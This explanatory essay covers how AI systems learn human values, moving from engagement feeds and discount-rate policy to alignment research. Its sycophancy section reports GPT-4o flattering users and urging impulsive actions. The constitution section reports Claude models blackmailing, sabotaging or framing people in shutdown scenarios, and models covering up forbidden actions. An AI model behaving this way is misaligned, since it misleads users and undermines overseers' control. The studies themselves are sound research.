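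Showing an AI their choices instead of giving it instructions helped most for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Under the theory, she should still prefer the $30 when both chances are divided by four, to 25% for the $30 and 20% for the $40. Many people switch to the $40. (The probabilities come from the experiment and the amounts are invented.) Ellis and Huang could observe up to four departures like this per person. Each departure was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 points for the AI given instructions and 2.6 points for the AI given choices. For people who never departed from the theory, the two AIs were about equally accurate.

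At this point the experiment also stops being informative about values. If someone pointed out the switch to her, she might call it a mistake and want an AI that didn't repeat it. But Ellis and Huang scored each AI against further choices, so it would gain a point for repeating the switch and lose one for correcting it. The same would happen with Nina, who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If she wrote "always wait for the larger sum", an AI that obeyed her would get the next question wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that present bias may make it unclear what a person truly prefers. They could have asked people afterwards which AI's decisions they would rather keep, which might have produced a different winner.

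The later questions also closely resembled the earlier ones, and a couple were the same lotteries with stakes ten times higher. This similarity gives past choices an advantage over instructions. Instructions might do better when an AI has to act in a situation its user has never faced.

People also couldn't tell which method suited them. Everyone had to pick one of the two AIs to choose for them. When one was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which Ellis and Huang couldn't distinguish from chance. This experiment gives little reason to expect that users would pick the more accurate option if they could decide whether an assistant follows their habits or their instructions, though there are other reasons to let them decide.

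When an AI learns from both sources, someone still has to decide how far it should trust each one. The two predictions conflicted on about a quarter of the questions, and in those cases Claude sided with the instructions 67% of the time. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it sided with the instructions only 49% of the time. They suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, though they didn't test this. The designer of Maya's assistant made the decision by setting β, but for these models it was a side effect of training.

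### Longer sessions and happier users

Social media platforms learn from much quicker behaviour than lottery choices, which people thought about for a few seconds. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A ranking like this treats engagement as a revealed preference.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how this can fail even when a platform cares only about its users' welfare. Their user has a reflective side and an impulsive side, and a visit goes as follows:

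1. The reflective side decides whether to open the app.
2. Each item is worth v to the reflective side and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q.
3. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p. If it does, the user carries on automatically, even if the reflective side has had enough.

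The average session then lasts T items and is worth S to the reflective side, where

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula represents the part of the session after the reflective side has lost interest. This part makes the session longer but less valuable. The table gives invented examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
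|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the last two rows, although users get nineteen times as much value from one as from the other. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions reach 20 items, and the visit is then worth nothing to the user. Raising p further makes the user quit. Engineers would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse without warning.

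When the most gripping videos are also better videos, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl whenever guests empty it. This works for salad but may not for potato chips, which guests may keep eating when they would rather stop, and the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether they wanted more.

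In the model, the reflective side's preferences count as the person's real ones, which is the same kind of assumption Pigou made about impatience. If we accept it, coming back next week is better evidence of what a user values than staying on the app late tonight, because the reflective side decides whether to visit at all. Some researchers have designed recommendation systems around return visits for this reason. But people also open apps out of habit, so return visits are imperfect evidence of what they value.

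### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preference on real feeds. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, plus the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

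| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Yet users in the audit barely preferred its selection overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those a chronological feed would have shown them. This comparison is cleaner than most in the discounting literature, because the behaviour and the stated judgments both concern what similar users want from the same feed.

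Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference, made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. It was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from political opponents, so it may have made readers' bubbles worse. Readers felt no better about the other side than they did with the engagement feed.

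The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A platform could choose from many more, which might include civil tweets from the other side that users would be glad to see. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Still, the result is a reason not to treat everything people say as their considered judgment. The question "Do you want to see tweets like this?" is about what people privately want, and they can sincerely answer that they enjoy seeing their opponents insulted. In a survey that Milli and colleagues cite, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked a public question instead, and American adults said that platforms amplify hostile content but should not. The same person could give both answers without contradiction.

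Milli and colleagues also tried a small change to the stated-preference feed. When a user liked two tweets equally, the feed showed the one without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostility and avoided the narrower mix of views. It worked because the researchers added their own judgment about what is good for society and applied it only where users had no preference.

### Ratings and flattery

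Chatbot developers also collect reactions in the moment. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 it began using those reactions as an extra reward signal in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what followed, describes how the updated version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

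An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can push a model towards flattery. A user asks whether to quit her job to sell candles. The main reward signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal gets 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the split is 70% to 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7. Training then pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation, even though the main signal still has most of the weight.

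In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that several changes that looked good separately, including the thumbs data, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, which OpenAI says may have contributed too. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, which would require training the same model with and without it and comparing the two.

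OpenAI's account is better evidence of how the company chose between sources. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions over this considered judgment. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases on the basis of expert judgment even when user trials look good. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had already admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

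The user gives a thumbs-up seconds after the answer. When the candle business fails a year later, nobody asks her for another rating. Unless she foresaw the failure when she rated the answer, the reward gives it no weight, which is a steeper discount than any in the economists' surveys.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general criticism. The team, mostly at Google, uses "alignment myopia" to mean training that focuses on immediate preferences and neglects longer-term consequences. They list what people gain from AI straight away and what they may lose later. For example, a student gets an essay finished but doesn't learn to write one, and a lonely person finds a companion that never disagrees, then becomes less patient with friends who do.

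Denton and colleagues support part of this with a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. They also cite contrary evidence that well-designed AI tutoring can support learning over time, and that companion chatbots seem to reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have some social contact.

The further claim, that short-term feedback causes the long-term harm, rests on argument. Studies of people who use AI can't show how those people would have fared with a chatbot trained differently. The cancer specialists might have lost expertise with any tool that did part of their job well. Denton and colleagues themselves say that training methods are not the only cause. To test the claim, researchers would have to give one group a chatbot trained on instant ratings, give another group one trained on ratings collected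 months later, and follow both. The later ratings would be slow to collect, and users might struggle to remember which advice had helped.

Even good long-term data would not settle when an AI should override a request for the user's later benefit. A chatbot that withholds an answer so that a student will learn more is overruling the student's request. The student may be grateful later, but may also have had a sensible reason for wanting the answer at the time.

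### Training on written principles

Anthropic trains its models on what it calls a constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The company treats the document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of teaching such principles. Claude models were already known to sometimes blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in fictional scenarios where an AI faced being shut down or replaced. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it still did these things.

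| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 1% |
| A far smaller set in which the AI advises a person with a dilemma | 1% |

Showing the AI the right behaviour helped only a little, but adding the reasons for it helped a great deal. The last row is more surprising because the AI in those examples faces no temptation itself and only talks to a user who does. That set was also 28 times smaller than the one in the row above. Most of its benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misconduct rose to 19%.

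This is plausibly because many different goals fit the same good behaviour, just as several rewards fitted Rosa's walk over the bridge. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer might have learned to respect people, or only to avoid similar situations. An explanation of the behaviour rules out some of those possibilities.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories were related to blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

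Narrower training, using examples that closely resembled the test scenarios, reduced misconduct in those scenarios but not in separate audits of the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this approach risky because it hides a problem without fixing it. The models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so they had learned what the constitution says about Claude without fully applying it to themselves.

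Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered a limited set of scenarios and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. Both assessments can be right, because although reasons and principles generalise better than bare examples, they may still not generalise well enough.

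The experiment didn't compare considered judgment with behaviour, so the table doesn't show that considered judgment is the better source. Claude models generated the examples, with and without reasons, following a standard set by one company. No group of people supplied choices or opinions. The tests measured how the model behaved, so a model could pass all of them while following principles that most people reject. To find out whether the model reflects a population's values, researchers would have to ask that population about the model's decisions, or build the principles from people's answers in the first place, as in the moral graph proposal.

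### When a system changes what it learns from

A system in daily use can change the user's values while it learns them. Suppose Maya's banking app shows her a holiday offer whenever she has $100 left over. She starts to spend more, the app infers that she is impatient, and it shows her more offers. Its predictions become more accurate each month, partly because its offers cause the spending it predicts.

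AI can also change people's stated views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views towards the model's. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. The second change was probably an improvement, but a developer who surveys people after they have used an AI is still partly measuring the AI's influence on them.

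A system rewarded in training for predicting or pleasing people can score better by making them more predictable or easier to please, even if it has no plan to influence them. Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier work on such hidden incentives.

Their own paper models a quieter problem, in which an assistant holds people to values they would otherwise have left behind. Each user's values are a position V, and the assistant's picture of those values is M. Circumstances also change, so that the values that would serve the user best are at E. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, each period works like this:

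- The assistant corrects a fraction λ of its error, so M moves by λ(V − M).
- The user learns from experience and moves by w(E − V).
- The assistant's advice reflects its older picture of the user, which pulls the user back by α(V − M).

If E moves at a steady speed s, all three end up moving at that speed. The assistant then trails the user by s/λ, and the user trails circumstances by

s(1 + α/λ)/w

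Suppose E moves one unit a year and w is 0.5. Without an assistant, α is zero and the user's values lag two years behind E. With an α of 0.5 and an assistant that corrects a quarter of its error each year, the lag is six years. If the assistant corrects its whole error every year, the lag is three years. These numbers are invented, but the equations come from the paper. Faster learning shortens the lag, but an assistant that learns only from the past still leaves the user further behind than having no assistant.

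Users may not notice. In the model, people rely on an assistant more when its picture matches their own values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

This is a simulation, and it assumes the influence it is meant to study. It also treats falling behind E as a loss, although the paper concedes that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. In this model, someone who kept their views on human rights while their society turned authoritarian would look badly out of date.

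Evidence from real platforms is mixed. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which changing how Facebook and Instagram ranked people's feeds for up to three months had no significant effect on how they felt about political opponents. The experiment couldn't detect slower changes, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm rewards. Milli and colleagues note a related problem in their own audit. Its chronological feed was meant to reflect users' free choices about whom to follow, but the algorithm had suggested some of those accounts. After years of use, researchers may have no behaviour unaffected by the algorithm to use as a baseline.

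A developer who detects such a change must still decide whether Maya's old values or her new ones should count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values. Choosing the weights again raises the question of how much a later self should count, which economists disagree about when they discuss discounting within a single life.

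### Discounting by language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of one month to five years. By varying the delayed sum, they found the sum at which each model changed its choice. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and fitted a constant rate poorly. Answers from the larger models they tested fitted the hyperbolic curve better. They left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

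People who discount hyperbolically tend to reverse their plans, as Nina did on the thirtieth day. An AI that discounted hyperbolically when managing someone's savings would keep making sensible plans and then abandoning them.

Mazeika and colleagues didn't show that GPT-4o does this, since one of the two options was always $1,000 now. The model's answers were also only statements, because it would not receive any money or have to wait for it.

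A hyperbolic curve needn't come from present bias, either. Averaging Stern's and Nordhaus's present values produced a rate that falls over time, although each man's own rate is constant. A language model trained on millions of writers could do something similar. If the writers' rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging their discount factors for a delay of d gives exactly 1/(1 + kd), the hyperbolic formula. This is only a possible explanation, but if it is right, the model learned from people's disagreement and not from their impatience.

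GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its curve is weak evidence of how a current model discounts. Anyone who plans to let an AI weigh outcomes at different times would have to test that model, and should include choices between two future dates.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them specific cases. For example, they might ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then put the model in control of a car that can swerve. The chance of choosing in line with a given principle differed between the general question and the cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this difference may be reasonable. In one case, swerving would kill two people, and accepting one death to save five doesn't commit a model to accepting two.

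In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the gap between the values models state and those their decisions reveal depends heavily on how researchers ask. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then worked out a second ranking from the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

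| What the model could answer | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| One of two options, in both parts | About 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends", when comparing values in the abstract | About 0.7 for the same model |
| Also "equal" or "depends", in both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could answer "equal" or "it depends" when comparing two values, their remaining answers reflected stronger preferences, which predicted their decisions better. But when they had the same options in the dilemmas, many declined to choose so often that too few decisions remained for a meaningful ranking. Forcing them to choose had made them look more decisive than they were. People's answers to questions about money in thirty years were just as sensitive to wording.

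Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking more consistently, but many followed it less consistently, including all the Claude models they tested. A developer who asks a model what it values and writes the answer into its instructions may therefore make the model follow those values less closely.

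## Who has the authority to set the values

Anyone who trains an AI system on clicks, ratings or written principles decides whose views will shape how it treats everyone else. Economists who advise governments on discounting have had to defend a similar power. Many who favour market rates do so on democratic grounds, arguing that the public never authorised analysts to replace its preferences with their own. On this view, if citizens discount the future at 5% a year, an economist who uses 1.4% in an official calculation because philosophers recommend it is overruling the public without having been elected.

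The argument is right that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to decide for everybody else, even though a philosopher may understand discounting better than most voters do. It is much less clear that a government can use a market rate to learn what its citizens want.

### Who counts in a market

An investor with $10 million in bonds has about a thousand times as much influence on the interest rate as one with $10,000, and someone who neither saves nor borrows has none. Foreign central banks and pension funds also buy American government bonds, so a Norwegian pensioner may affect the American market rate more than an American who lives from one pay cheque to the next.

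Governments influence the rate too. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, points out that American monetary policy deliberately held down bond yields for part of the period used to set a recent official discount rate. An analyst who treated those yields as the public's view would partly have been measuring central bank policy.

People born after 2060 will live with the results of today's climate policy, but they can't take part in today's bond market. The same objection applies to elections, since the unborn don't vote. Someone who thinks, as Marglin did, that a democracy should follow only its present members will not see their absence as a special problem for markets.

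The last problem is that people's private choices don't show that they consent to a public policy. Someone who opens a savings account at 5% has agreed to a contract with a bank, but nobody asked her whether the government should discount flood damage in 2126 at the same rate. Similarly, someone who buys a cheap flight hasn't voted for a new runway.

A defender of market rates can reply that a flawed count of millions of people is still better than one professor's moral judgment. That may be true, but an elected government has a better claim than either to choose the rate. The democratic argument is a good reason to let it decide, but doesn't settle whether it should choose the market rate.

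### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that nobody can describe how society discounts without first making ethical choices about whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine the measurements.

The usual descriptive approach counts only people alive today, measures their behaviour in particular financial markets and combines the results by "one dollar, one vote." Baum finds two versions of the prescriptive approach. In the elitist version, the experts who run the analysis count only their own views and settle any differences among themselves. In the populist version, they count future people as well as present ones and give equal weight to equally strong preferences. To compare how strong preferences are, they have to assume how much an extra dollar matters to rich and poor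 people, and η represents this assumption in the Ramsey rule. Neither approach gives animals standing.

Baum was writing about discounting, but AI developers face the same three choices.

| | Log of users' clicks | Panel of paid raters | Principles written by a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has standing** | People who use the product | People the company hires | The authors and anyone they consult |
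| **How the developer measures views** | What users open, watch or buy | Which of two answers raters pick, under the company's instructions | What the authors write after discussion |
| **How the developer combines them** | One click, one vote | One comparison, one vote, pooled into a single score | However the authors settle disagreements |

It is easy to overlook who is entitled to a say in an AI's values. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint about her landlord. She can give the result a thumbs-up if she likes it, but the landlord can't rate it, even though he may have to answer a false accusation in it.

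Measurement can also lose information a developer needs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) observe in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public.

Baum concludes that both approaches are equally descriptive and prescriptive, and that analysts cannot avoid imposing their own views. The second claim seems right, although market data still limit how far economists can do so. A body with a mandate, such as a legislature, could make the three choices. Kelleher and Wagner ask whether economists should present their rankings as policy recommendations at all. Economists could instead report the results at several discount rates and let officials choose.

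### Combining people who disagree

In a hypothetical town, half of the residents discount the future at 1% a year and half at 5%. To give everyone equal weight, the council averages their discount factors, the values the two halves place today on a dollar at a later date. For a dollar in ten years, the factors are 0.905 and 0.614, and their average corresponds to a discount rate of 2.8%. For a dollar in a hundred years, they are 0.370 and 0.008, and the average corresponds to 1.7%. As in the average of Stern's and Nordhaus's present values, the more patient side accounts for nearly all of the total over a century.

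The council could have combined the same views in other ways. Chambers and Echenique's *On Multiple Discount Rates* studies three rules for people who can't agree on a rate. The first ranks one project above another only if it does better at every discount rate under consideration, the second uses an average discount factor, and the third judges each project by its lowest discounted value at any of those rates. The table applies versions of these rules, and two others, to the $1 million flood loss a century away.

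| How the council combines views | Value today of preventing the flood | Does it build a $100,000 barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two discount rates | $52,000 | No |
| Average the two discount factors for year 100 | $189,000 | Yes |
| Average those factors by wealth, if the impatient half owns 80% | $80,000 | No |
| Use the lowest value | $7,600 | No |
| Require agreement at both rates | $7,600 to $370,000 | The rule gives no answer |

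The council hasn't misreported anyone's views in any of these rows. Whoever picks the rule still decides whether the town gets its barrier.

Martin Weitzman worked out the averaging of discount factors for a whole spread of opinions in his 2001 paper on "gamma discounting". He asked 2,160 economists with doctorates what rate they would use for climate policy. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rates. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, averaging everyone's discount factors gives a rate at year t of

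r(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

With Weitzman's figures, the rate starts at 4% and falls to 3.3% after ten years and 1.2% after a hundred. Preventing the flood is worth about $123,000 at these rates, compared with $20,000 at a constant 4%. More disagreement makes the rate fall faster, even if the average opinion stays the same.

Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, applied this reasoning to the general public. They took survey data on 79,273 people in 76 countries and converted each person's attitudes to time and risk into a δ and an η. They then used each pair of values to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more ton of emissions. With the world's average δ and η, the social cost was $5.40 per ton of carbon. The average of the individual results was $30.50, or 5.6 times as much.

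Dong and colleagues describe the $30.50 as direct democracy because it counts each person equally. However, the median respondent's figure was only $7, which is closer to what would win a majority vote. The average is much higher because a few very patient people have extremely high figures, while nobody's can fall below zero. Using the average could also tempt people to exaggerate. Someone who wanted a strict climate policy could raise it a lot by claiming to be extremely patient, whereas an opponent could do little to lower it.

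Counting each country equally raised the average to $34, weighting countries by economic output raised it to $43, and giving extra weight to poor countries raised it to $55. Weighting by wealth increased concern for the future in this case because the Netherlands, Sweden and some other rich countries had above-average figures. It might have the opposite effect inside a country, where poorer people can look impatient because they are short of cash, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

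Their dollar figures depend on converting the survey's scores into discount rates, which the researchers did by stretching the scores to match the range of answers that experts gave Drupp and colleagues. The survey question was also a private one, about how willing people were to give up something today for a larger personal benefit later. Under other assumptions about climate damage, growth and preferences, the averaging raised the social cost of carbon by 2.7 to 195 times.

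### Groups that change their minds

Averaging discount factors creates another problem, even if everyone agrees to do it. Suppose the same town can have $1 million in 2056 or $1.25 million in 2066.

| Date of the decision | Average value of $1 million in 2056 | Average value of $1.25 million in 2066 | The town's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $487,000 | $509,000 | Wait until 2066 |
| 2056 | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | Take the money now |

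Everyone in the town is consistent. In both years, the patient half prefers to wait and the impatient half prefers the earlier payment. In 2026 both payments are so distant that the impatient residents put little value on either, and the patient residents' view prevails. By 2056 the money is close, and the impatient residents care about it as much as the patient residents do.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied groups whose members have different discount rates but must share the same stream of benefits. They proved in 2015 that if such a group combines its members' preferences in a way that respects unanimous agreement and doesn't let one person decide everything, it will sometimes reverse its plans. In a laboratory experiment they had published a year earlier, people chose shared streams of benefits on behalf of others. About three quarters of them showed present bias,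 and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

The town could avoid the reversal by making its 2026 decision binding. But following that plan in 2056 would give the patient half about 3.2 times the weight of the impatient half, because that is the ratio of their discount factors over thirty years. Residents in 2056 could reasonably ask why they should accept those weights.

An AI that combined its users' preferences in this way could behave like Nina, who planned to wait and then took the $100, even if none of its users behaved that way. Its developers would have to decide whether it should keep to its old plans or make new ones each year.

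Combining chatbot ratings raises a simpler problem. If 60% of raters prefer that a chatbot refuse a certain request and 40% prefer that it help, the usual formula scores refusal about 0.4 points higher. Training that pushed hard enough towards the higher score would make the chatbot refuse every time, even if the 40% cared a great deal and the 60% hardly minded.

### Circular A-4

The United States has changed its official discount rate twice in recent years, and each change affected which regulations looked worthwhile. Circular A-4 is the guidance federal agencies use to compare a regulation's costs and benefits. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, first issued it in September 2003 and told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%.

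Both rates came from market data. According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the 2003 circular described 7% as the average before-tax return on private capital and 3% as the "social rate of time preference". OMB based the 3% on the return on long-term government bonds. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, notes that OMB used almost the same method for the 2% rate it adopted in November 2023. The rate fell mostly because bond yields had fallen.

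OMB (2023) averaged the inflation-adjusted yields on ten-year Treasury bonds from 1993 to 2022 and got 1.7%. It then added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation, which brought the rate to 2%. For the distant future, OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates and averaged the discount factors, as Weitzman had done with opinions. The official rate would stay at 2% until 2079 and then fall gradually, reaching 1.1% in 2164.

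The new guidance also dropped the 7% rate. According to *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the revision, agencies were instead to adjust directly for investment that a regulation displaced. The article adds that moving from 3% to 2% can by itself more than double the social cost of carbon.

| Guidance | Rate | Market data behind it | $1 million in 100 years, valued in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
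| 2003 | 3% | Return on government bonds | $52,000 |
| 2003 | 7% | Before-tax return on private capital | $1,200 |
| 2023 | 2%, falling after 2079 | Yields on ten-year Treasury bonds, 1993 to 2022 | $154,000 |

A $100,000 flood barrier passes under the 2023 guidance, if it displaces no investment, and fails at both of the 2003 rates.

Cordes dates the government's withdrawal of the 2023 Circular A-4 to January 2025, while Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, date it to February, because the withdrawal took two steps. On 31 January, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB dates the memorandum that did this to 12 February. The Department of Transportation had already acted on 29 January, as the Sabin Center for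 Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon* records. On 8 April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes.

The 2023 guidance had applied to newly proposed rules for less than a year. For most final rules it had lasted six weeks.

The two changes followed different procedures. OMB published a draft in April 2023, invited public comments and asked eight experts to review it. Cordes, one of the eight, thought the draft's single rate of 1.7% was falsely precise and suggested 3%, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, made a point much like Baum's when it urged OMB, in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, to admit that the discount rate is "a normative policy choice". The 2025 order contained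 no new estimate of interest rates and no argument about future generations. Its stated aim was to cut what private parties spend on complying with regulations.

Officials also decide where each discount rate applies. OIRA, the office that reviews regulations, uses only a 7% rate to track savings from deregulation, as its *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains. At that rate, a one-time saving of $200 million counts as $14 million a year forever, compared with $6 million at 3%. OIRA says it chose one rate for simplicity, and that the choice doesn't favour costs or savings because either can come first. But a high rate makes any one-off saving count for more against a permanent cost.

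An elected president has a better claim to set the discount rate than an economist does. But few people can have been thinking about Treasury yields when they voted in 2024. A rate that depends on who is president could also change every four years, while a flood barrier may have to last a century. Britain's ministers accepted a published review and agreed to repeat it every five years, which makes their choice easier to examine.

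### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel and Ghazavi ask who has the right to choose the values in AI systems when people hold so many competing views. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, had proposed an answer in a 2020 paper. He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their moral differences. He opposed trying to find the one true morality and build it in, because people would still disagree about it, and some would have other people's values imposed on them.

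Gabriel considered several ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, where people support the same rule for different reasons. A Muslim, a Buddhist and an atheist might all accept a human right not to be tortured. Another is to work out what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, which the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance. A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or discussion.

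Behind the veil of ignorance, the choice of δ is fairly clear. Someone who didn't know whether she would live in 2026 or 2126 would have little reason to give people in 2126 less weight. She would still have to choose η, and her choice would depend on how much she feared being born poor. Gabriel's paper is about AI and doesn't apply the veil to discounting.

An overlapping consensus can also break down when people have to apply it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied written survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries on how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular value, at 49%, and most of the others were each below 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A chatbot answering a question about a fashionable diet may have to decide which of these comes first.

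Fair agreement on a principle may give a developer the authority to use it, but even a principle that everybody accepts can be wrong. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the possibility that a whole society has a moral blind spot, and mention the philosopher Allen Buchanan's suggestion that good institutions can make such errors less likely.

### Asking the public

The best-known attempt to write an AI's principles with public help is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran in 2023. It worked roughly as follows:

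1. About 1,000 Americans, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could also add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed unsuitable or repeated statements and kept those with wide support.
3. They reworded the statements as principles, trained a model on them and compared it with a model trained on principles that Anthropic had written.

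The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test, and was about as helpful and as good at language and mathematics as the other model.

To choose the statements, the researchers needed a rule for combining votes. The voting software, Polis, sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. Each statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other. If the groups are equal in size, a statement supported by 95% of one and 35% of the other has 65% support overall but scores only 0.33. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher, even though fewer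 people support it.

This rule protects the smaller group and favours statements that few people dispute. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither side's statement became a principle, and the model got no public guidance on that question.

The experiment had other limits. All the participants were American, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise. The participants voted on short statements without having to discuss them, so the results are closer to stated preferences than to considered judgments. The researchers controlled the editing, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the principles in its products.

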